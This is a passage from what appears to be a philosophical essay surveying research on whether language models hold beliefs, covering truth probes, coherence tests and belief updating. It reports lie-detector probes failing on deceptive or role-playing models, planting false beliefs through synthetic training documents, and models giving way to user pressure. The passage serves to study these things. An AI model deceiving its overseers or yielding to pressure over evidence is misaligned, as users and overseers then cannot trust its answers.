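- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If the probe marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same reading, and it should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or".
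- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces text, in the way that one relies on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to be accurate only on easy questions, just as someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with sentences about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy. They ask for accuracy rather than reasonableness, even though people can have reasonable beliefs that are false. They argue that reasonableness is much harder to test, and that we credit a model with beliefs to explain its success, which true beliefs explain better.

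A probe can be accurate and still fail the use criterion. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract correct answers from activations that the model uses in some other way.

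A state can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein think the better a state meets the criteria, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Their accuracy criterion corresponds to the weak reading's information condition, and their use criterion covers its use and fit conditions. The weak reading also requires some coherence, because a state that changes with the wording of a sentence may carry information only about the words.

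Uniformity is different because it is a pragmatic requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. A model might track truth in one way for cities and another for numbers. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a probe trained on cities to find out what it believes about numbers.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on sentences they had labelled as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and Azaria and Mitchell applied it to two language models with roughly seven billion weights each. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, to make sure it had not just learned about one topic.

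Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and it again did well on topics outside its training. They then tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the share of sentences that it classified correctly at one of the model's last layers, where guessing would get about half right:

| Topic | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after more training |
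|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Companies | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |

For the last column, they trained the probe on the plain sentences about both topics and on negated sentences about the other topic, and it still did poorly. The probe therefore meets the accuracy criterion on the original sentences but fails the coherence criterion.

A score of 0.373 is worse than guessing, possibly because the probe was detecting whether the words in a sentence are closely associated. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe for association would be right about most affirmative sentences and wrong about most negated ones.

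Researchers can add negated sentences to the training set, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more basic problem would remain. They draw an analogy with a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The program may learn to recognise grass, and so call a cow on a beach a camel. Researchers can fix this by adding photographs of cows on beaches. With truth, they can only train on sentences that they can label confidently, and these tend to be sentences that most people believe and that textbooks contain. A probe for "widely believed" or "accepted by scientists" would do just as well on them. To separate these features from truth, researchers would need sentences about matters such as free will or the effects of a minimum wage, which nobody can label without dispute.

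### Searching for consistency instead

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model pairs of opposite statements and trained a linear probe to assign each statement a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the number for a statement and p⁻ the number for its opposite, the loss for the pair is

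L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second penalises numbers close to 0.5, since the probe could otherwise make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything. Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs and never uses the right answers.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward particular answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still had information about the right answers when it was imitating the wrong ones.

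But features other than truth can minimise the same loss. For the pair "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", a probe that detects truth might output 0.01 and 0.99, for a loss of 0.0001. A probe that outputs 0.99 for every sentence without "not" and 0.01 for every sentence with it has the same loss, although it classifies "The earth is flat" as true. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation, so that the two groups of sentences would no longer differ in an obvious way.

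This precaution did not work when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b. In one layer, the probe passed this test of coherence, with an average loss of only 0.003, but it failed the accuracy criterion, classifying 56.8% of sentences correctly when the lowest possible score was 50%. Its average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one.

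Even if the method hid the word "not" better, a probe could be perfectly consistent while tracking something other than truth. A probe for "true and widely believed" could be, because the probability that a claim is both and the probability that it is either false or not widely believed add up to 1. So could many other probes. The method also cannot measure credences, because the second term in the loss pushes the probe toward 0 or 1 even if the model's state is closer to 0.6.

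### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to the failures on negation by choosing their sentences more carefully. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

Marks and Tegmark first gave the model a few statements followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a false one to judge, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they used a method called patching, copying activations from the second run into the first, one at a time. Copying the activations over the statement's last word and full stop made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". The model has processed the whole statement by that point, so Marks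 and Tegmark thought these activations were the most likely place to find a representation of its truth.

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the larger models' activations as points in space, true and false statements on the same topic formed separate groups. The simplest way to find the direction from one group to the other is to subtract their averages:

truth direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

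A probe can then classify a new statement by how far its activation lies along this direction. Marks and Tegmark also found that shifting activations along it made the model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when its task is to judge whether a statement is true.

The direction tracks more than how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although this makes the sentence false. For the negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability were correlated at −0.89, so a probe that followed probability would have got most of them wrong.

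In a later recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* compares the published probes with a baseline that sees only the words of a sentence and not the model's activations. The figures are shares of statements classified correctly:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Words only | 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
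| "Larger than" alone | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first row is strong evidence for a general marker of truth, because comparisons of numbers have little to do with Spanish vocabulary. The second row shows that a probe can easily pick up something other than truth. If every true training sentence puts the larger number first, the probe can learn to detect that order, and will then be wrong about nearly every sentence with "smaller than". Training on both kinds of comparison removes this shortcut.

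Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would distinguish true sentences from false ones. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that registers whether a text has been accurate so far can better predict the rest. When they trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern, it first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. They also found signs of the pattern in ordinary language models.

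### One direction or several

Truth directions differ from layer to layer within the same model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranked every pair backwards. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 1 on other plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both. The model seems to represent something like association in early layers and the truth of the whole sentence in later ones. This can't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negation, because those probes read from late layers.

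In a later layer, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities. But probes did not carry over well to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The probes' directions changed when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one.

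Some of these failures would be expected even if the models had beliefs. A person who reads the statement about five cities has no opinion about it until they count, and a model that hasn't counted likewise has no truth value to represent. But a probe trained on the lists of five scored 0.82, so the model had information about whether those statements were true, in a form that the other probe could not detect. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to about nine billion weights, and larger models may represent truth more uniformly.

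*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that these results fit together because a model can have both a general marker of truth and more specialised ones. The researchers trained probes on several kinds of truth at once, including truth in fiction and truth by definition, and found directions that separated true statements from false ones for every kind. After removing these directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for one kind of truth but did little better than chance on the rest.

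*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a probe's reading of a sentence can also depend on the text before it. Some of this dependence is appropriate, because people also change their minds when they learn something relevant. But the earlier text can also tell the model to play a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes did not reliably distinguish the false answers from the correct ones.

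One possible explanation is that the probes register what is true according to the character. If so, a reading of "true" does not show that the model would rely on the statement after it stopped playing the part. Probes are also less accurate on models trained to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) studied 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said, and the probes' accuracy dropped sharply.

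### All four criteria at once

Most of these studies test one or two of the criteria. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four to a range of language models. The "heads" of the title are attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention mechanism in each layer of a transformer. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the outputs of single heads and on the vector that passes up through the layers.

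The large models did well on accuracy. They also met the use criterion, because pushing activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' behaviour reliably. Coherence was moderate. The models met the uniformity criterion when the probes' training data were diverse, and the results were especially good for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

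That conclusion also holds on the weak reading. The combination of accuracy and use matters most, because it answers the worry about the uncle. If a probe extracted information the model never used, researchers would have no reason to expect that pushing activations along the probe's direction would change what the model does. Moderate coherence is a weakness, but how serious it is depends on where the inconsistencies occur. If a model marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, it is hard to say what it believes about Paris. An inconsistency between two long, complicated sentences would matter much less, since people are often inconsistent in that way too.

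The dependence on diverse training data fits Marks and Tegmark's results with "larger than" and "smaller than". The weak reading doesn't require a single marker of truth. Even if a probe trained on many topics only blends several separate markers into one direction, as a sceptic could say, the model still carries and uses information about each topic.

### Paris or New York

Instead of looking for truth, one can look for particular answers inside a model and see which of them guides it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* does this with questions such as "What is the capital of France?", adding a false suggestion such as New York to the prompt. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer. While it does so, the researchers measure how strongly each city is present in its activations:

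1. They take the activation at one layer and one point in the model's reasoning.
2. They insert it into a separate run of the model in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue.
3. If the continuation mentions Paris, the activation counts as encoding Paris.
4. They repeat this across many layers and points. The share of activations that encode Paris is its "belief dominance".

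Subtracting New York's dominance from Paris's gives a number that is positive when Paris is ahead. The table gives the median over 300 questions of this sort for two models, Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.3 70B:

| Added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
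| The same claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning New York has little effect, so the measure does not just reflect which words are in the prompt. The claim about the capital has a large effect, and in both models the effect is larger when the claim comes from an encyclopaedia than from a Reddit post, which is how a belief should depend on evidence.

However, the measure also changes with instructions. It was −0.49 when the prompt told Gemma to treat the user's input as absolutely authoritative, and −0.01 when the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge. An instruction to defer to someone provides hardly any evidence about France. Friedman and Duede's lawyer, who accepts for the purposes of the trial that the client is innocent, would respond to instructions in the same way. So belief dominance seems to measure what a model goes along with, which includes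 what it believes but may also include what it merely accepts.

To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers took an activation that encoded only the city the model had not chosen and added it at intervals to the model's activations as it reasoned. They counted this as a success if the model's relative preference between the two cities shifted in the intended direction, which would happen half the time by chance. With Gemma, the success rate was 85.4% when they strengthened the false answer and 66.7% when they strengthened the true one. With Llama, the rates were 75.5% and 83.3%. Random noise and unrelated activations had no similar effect.

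The states therefore carry information and help determine the answer. But "Paris" is a concept, not a proposition, and strengthening "New York" might make a model more likely to write those words whatever the question. Asking which river runs through the French capital would be a better test. If the model answered "the Hudson" after the intervention, it would be using the claim that New York is the capital of France, because a tendency to write "New York" would not by itself produce that answer.

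The study also tested whether models can report on these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, they classified the dominance of their own candidate answers as low, medium or high with 42–54% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers added an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the prompt, Gemma reported high dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. On the weak reading, a model can have beliefs without being able to report them. But if the results hold up, its reports may have some connection with its inner states and not merely repeat how people talk about theirs.

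### Cakes baked at 450°F

Accuracy tests cannot distinguish a model that represents what it believes from one that represents what is widely accepted. One way around this is to give a model a false belief that hardly anybody else holds. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, including that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

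They compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B. The first asserted the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second edited the weights directly, using a newer relative of the method that had made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For the third, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. Llama was then trained on these along with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

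Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model had taken up the claim. Besides asking about cakes, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last. Models that had seen a claim in the prompt or trained on the documents used it in such tasks, except for some of the most absurd claims. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

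A strict version of the weak reading requires this kind of flexible use. The model wrote 450 into the oven's code without being told to, and a state that affected only the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F" would not have caused that. Another result from Slocum and colleagues answers part of the worry about what probes detect. They trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge items and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, so it was tracking neither the truth nor what most people believe. It might still have been tracking what the model's training documents said, but the oven code shows that the model did more than store the documents' claims.

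Prompted and trained models began to differ when the researchers challenged them. The researchers either told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on the documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Giving Qwen3-32B, a different model, more time to reason did not consistently weaken its implanted beliefs either.

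*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow this gap by training a model on documents that agreed with whatever facts appeared in a special part of its prompt. The trained model held to these facts more firmly than an ordinary model would, but still abandoned them when challenged over several turns.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never really believed the claims. But an ordinary truth probe had classified the claims as true in those models too, and giving up a claim when challenged doesn't prove that a model never believed it. A prompted model has one piece of testimony for the claim and a great deal of training against it, so backing down is reasonable. The model that insists on 450°F after being told that its training was false looks more like Sheryl, who could not stop believing that the market was on Fridays.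 Resistance to challenge shows how entrenched a belief is, and on the weak reading a belief can last for only one conversation.

The prompted models may instead have been playing along, as they would with a character. Slocum and colleagues tried to detect such differences with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the probe to find any direction that separated false claims from true ones. It detected most of the false claims, but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. They point out that detecting a false claim does not show that the model disbelieved it. The artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

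### What would count against belief

Some results would be evidence against belief even in the weak sense. If probes could classify statements no better than a program given only the words, there would be no reason to think that the model carried any information about whether the statements were true. The recheck of Marks and Tegmark's probes rules this out for simple statements about numbers and Spanish words, but it remains possible for harder claims, such as those that require several steps of arithmetic.

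Changing a truth marker might alter only what a model says when asked to judge a statement, which would also count against belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a test in which a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers would push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommended the newspaper, it would be using the marker as a belief about umbrellas. If it called the sentence false but still recommended the umbrella, the marker would represent what to say in a true-or-false test. The document-trained models show that information in the weights can guide a wide range of tasks, but not that the truth direction guides them.

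A failure to find coherent readings is harder to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the method of Burns and colleagues to several probes and many related claims. If even the best set of probes gives inconsistent readings, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed the relevant states. Adding more probes could help distinguish these possibilities, but even repeated failures would not prove that the model has no such beliefs.

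The clearest evidence that a model lacks a belief would be that it repeats the claim but ignores it everywhere else, as models often did after direct editing. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept the false law of gravity is harder to classify. It used the law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

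## Whether language models behave steadily enough to have beliefs

A model that solves physics problems with a false law of gravity, but calls that law a mistake when it appears in a text, does not treat the law consistently. This worry applies to language models in general. If a model's answers change with the wording or the task, they don't seem to come from a single belief. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, and it says 10%. When the doctor rephrases the question, it says 40%. It then advises against a cheap blood test, but recommends betting at even odds that the patient is ill. Nobody could predict its next answer by assuming it believes the patient is healthy, or by assuming it believes the patient is ill.

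For that reason, interpretationists would say that the chatbot has no belief about the patient. The weak reading leads to much the same conclusion, because a state that affects only one of these answers may carry information about the wording but none about the patient's kidneys. But nobody is perfectly consistent, so the question is how steady models are and on what subjects. It also matters whether two conversations with the same model involve one believer or two.

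### Vipers and vertebrates

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure this. They treated belief as a matter of degree and studied models with only about 100 million weights. One test checked whether a model's answer stayed the same when a question was rephrased, for example from "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" to "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Another checked whether a model's answers were logically consistent. A model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain, and a model that denies the second claim should deny the first.

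| Test | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 69.5% |
| Rephrased database entries, such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to" | 25.8% |
| Right about a claim, and also about what follows from it | 85.6% |
| Rejects what follows from a claim, and also rejects the claim | 16.5% |

The third figure looks good, but a model could reach it by judging each sentence separately and usually being right. The fourth covers the cases where the model got the second sentence wrong, and in those cases it usually still accepted the first. So the models seem to have made little connection between being a vertebrate and having a brain.

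On the rephrased questions, the models were consistent 91.8% of the time when their original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong. One would expect this if they had something like beliefs on some subjects and were guessing on others, since a guess can easily change when the wording does. The models are tiny by present standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But the pattern is a reason to ask about consistency one subject at a time, instead of asking whether a model has beliefs in general.

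### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that standards of rationality do not apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, just as they do not apply to a toaster. Such a model learns from text that contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. A model that continues one document with "the vaccine is safe" and another with "the vaccine is dangerous" may therefore be predicting text well.

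Hofweber and colleagues think that training for truthfulness changes this. A model whose function includes giving true answers ought not to accept both a statement and its negation. They extend the argument to credences, which they define by asking a model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in p = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

One way to turn a model's word probabilities into a degree of belief in a proposition p is to ask it whether p is true and compare the probabilities of its possible replies. If it gives 0.6 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.2 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.2 to everything else, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This method relies on the answer to a single question, so it is less reliable when that answer is less steady. Hofweber and colleagues also say it would not work for a model that lies.

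Their argument that credences should obey the laws of probability comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. We can score these credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so a lower score is better. Whether or not it rains, this person's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50. Joyce proved that incoherent credences, meaning ones that break the laws of probability, always have a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible case. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

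It is hard to say whether chatbots meet this standard, because they have had both kinds of training. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may have accurately learned an inconsistent body of text. The weak reading can leave this open, because a model's consistency is evidence about what sort of state produces its answers, whether or not the model ought to be consistent.

### One hidden number and sixteen answers

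In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder published the most thorough behavioural test so far. They estimate a model's belief from many of its answers, much as a teacher judges what a student knows from a whole exam, and then check whether the estimate predicts the model's other answers.

They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- Medicine: does this patient, whose age, weight, habits and medical history the model can read, have chronic kidney disease?
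- A game of hidden roles: is this player a werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf up to this point?
- Social science: in this survey experiment, will the average response be higher in condition A than in condition B?

They asked the model sixteen questions about each case, including the full case description each time. Three were about how likely the event was, and the model had to answer one with a number, one by choosing among ranges, and one in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

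Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. Let z be the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. In one set, the three instructions were:

| Framing | Instruction | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | z ≥ 1/3 |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | 2z − (1 − z) > 0 |
| Errors | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 2z > 1 − z |

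The last two conditions both simplify to z > 1/3, so anyone who cares only about the average result should treat the three questions alike. In general, a bet at r to 1 and errors weighted r to 1 both give a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used values of 4, 9 and 19 for r, for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Their statistical model assigns each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. The reported probability should be close to z, with some random variation. For each decision j, the chance that the model acts depends on z in this way:

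ln[P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = αⱼ + βⱼ · ln[z / (1 − z)], where βⱼ > 0

The constant β determines how sharply behaviour changes as z rises, and α and β together determine where it changes. With β = 4 and α = 2.77, for example, a model would act 6% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 1/3, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. Because β has to be positive, a higher z always makes action more likely. If any relation between z and behaviour were allowed instead, one number could encode any pattern of answers, so success would be meaningless.

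Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on one group of cases. For each new case, they then estimated z from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

### How well the number predicts

For the most capable models, the predictions were good in all three domains. Their concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60–90% of the variation in these models' answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and predictability broadly rose with a model's general ability.

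A single hidden number per case, z, was also enough. When Smolin and Wilder allowed two, or a more flexible relation between z and the answers, the predictions didn't improve noticeably. If the models had used one assessment of the patient for bets and an unrelated one for screening, a second number should have helped.

In a harder test, they fitted the constants on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted decisions in the one left out. For the best models, the number still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. So someone who had seen a model decide only about kidney disease and survey experiments could predict a good deal about how it would vote in Werewolf, if they knew how likely it thought each player was to be a werewolf.

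For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Weaker models' reports were less predictive, and these models often made different decisions on matched questions. Such a model might need a higher z to accept a bet than to recommend a test, even though the two should have the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but are bad at turning them into numbers or following exact instructions. That seems reasonable, since a person can also have a fairly stable sense of how ill someone looks but be bad at working out betting odds.

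Given these results, the erratic chatbot in the opening example is a poor description of the best current models, at least for decisions of this kind. But the results don't show that the models stored a belief about each patient. The full profile was in every prompt, so a model could have assessed the patient afresh each time and reached about the same conclusion. On the weak reading, that assessment would still be an active belief if something in the activations carries it and guides the decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred z without examining the activations. A natural next step would be to train a probe to read z from the activations, then change the activations and see whether all sixteen answers shift together.

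A sceptic could also repeat the thermostat objection by saying that a simple medical risk calculator, connected to a few rules about thresholds and bets, would pass the kidney test. The calculator could not play Werewolf, but Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Other researchers have found that models do not always act in line with what they say. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to forecast events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event 30% when the market gives it 50% should bet against the event. No model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the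 time.

The market's figure can't easily explain this, because a model that moved its estimate partway toward it would still bet on the same side. Most of the models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. The bets weren't random either, since each model usually chose the same side under two different rules for valuing its winnings. Something steady other than the measured confidence was guiding the bets.

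Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from how researchers measure confidence. In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models backed down. A consistent model should give up its least confident answers first, which would score 1, while the reverse would score −1. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But on one set of factual questions, a small Llama model scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities of its next words, and 0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated the same answer. One of these measures must poorly reflect what the model was relying on. Pal and colleagues think that poor measures and unstable models probably both contribute to the inconsistency.

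A model's goals can also lead it to act in ways that don't match its confidence. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model maximising its score should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models state useful levels of confidence but keep answering when the penalties are high, and lose many points as a result. The models may believe that they could well be wrong but be more inclined to answer than to avoid penalties, perhaps because their training rewarded answering. The result is therefore weaker evidence against belief than it first appears.

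*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids assumptions about a model's preferences. Suppose a model gives each of forty patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only ten. If "30%" captures everything the model inferred from the evidence, those ten should be no more likely to have the disease than the other thirty. If they have it more often, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

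Yamin and colleagues tried this with four models on four medical tasks, and all sixteen combinations failed, though some failed by more than others. Using the model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Decisions clearly moved in step with reported probabilities in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. The other six were borderline.

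These failures are stronger evidence that models' reports are inaccurate than that models lack beliefs. If a model had credences of 0.28 and 0.32 that two patients were ill but reported 30% for both, its decisions could reflect a difference that was missing from its reports. A doctor who rounds probabilities would fail in the same way. Smolin and Wilder's method is less vulnerable to this problem because it combines many answers, and for capable models they found little information in the decisions beyond their estimate of z. Pal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with belief, but they come from an older generation of models, and Smolin and Wilder found much less coherence in weak models than in strong ones.

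### Probabilities that do not fit together

Credences that guide action can still break the laws of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such mistakes by asking models about related events, including how well a forthcoming Spider-Man film will score with critics. A model contradicts itself if it gives a score of at least 95% a higher probability than a score of at least 90%. Someone could make money from such contradictions. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, those probabilities make $1.10 a fair price for two tickets, one that pays $1 if A happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Whoever buys both at that price is certain to lose 10 cents. Filbry and colleagues found that models' probabilities often clashed when the questions were in separate chats, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within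 a single chat.

Models may also be inconsistent in how they respond to new evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' theorem when they revise their probabilities. Depending on how they were given the evidence, models either updated almost as the theorem requires or followed a rule of thumb they had learned. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. For example, if a model greatly overestimates how often measles occurs without a rash, Bayes' theorem will carry that error into its diagnosis, whereas a cruder rule might avoid it. In that case, the departure from Bayes' theorem shows that the model doesn't base its diagnosis on the probabilities it states about symptoms, but it could still have a belief about what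 is wrong with the patient.

More capable models generally do better here too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more coherently. Filbry and colleagues report that models usually violate Bayes' theorem when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models can calculate the correct probabilities exactly and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When the calculation has no exact solution, models that can run code still come close. People are also more coherent when they work out an answer on paper than when they answer at once, and we still count the conclusions they calculate as beliefs.

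But coherence can decline over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in long strategic games, models begin by updating in a roughly Bayesian way and then drift from it. In the early rounds, what researchers read from the models' internal states was closer to Bayesian than what the models said. This is further evidence that a model's words can imperfectly reflect steadier internal states.

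### Giving way under pressure

Some human beliefs are so basic that giving them up would change a person's whole picture of the world, and almost nothing will shift them. In March 2026, Sokol and colleagues tested whether language models have such core beliefs by challenging them on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most models failed to keep a stable picture of reality. Some recent models maintained key commitments better, but they also eventually abandoned them.

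A related test, *AGM-Bench*, gave seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information contradicted something they had accepted. The models usually accepted the new information and remained consistent. But they also dropped claims that the new information did not affect, and after several revisions they kept using information they should have given up. Models trained on step-by-step reasoning handled one revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as the revisions accumulated.

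Dropping unrelated claims is a serious fault, because it suggests that the model can't revise one belief without disturbing others. Yielding to pressure is more ambiguous. If a model agrees with a friendly user that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, its agreement may be mere politeness. Researchers could test this by asking it, in the same conversation, to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament. If it books a train to Madrid, only its stated answer has changed. If it sends the user to Barcelona, the claim has begun to guide its behaviour, and the model has acquired a false belief through pressure rather than evidence.

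### The same faults in people

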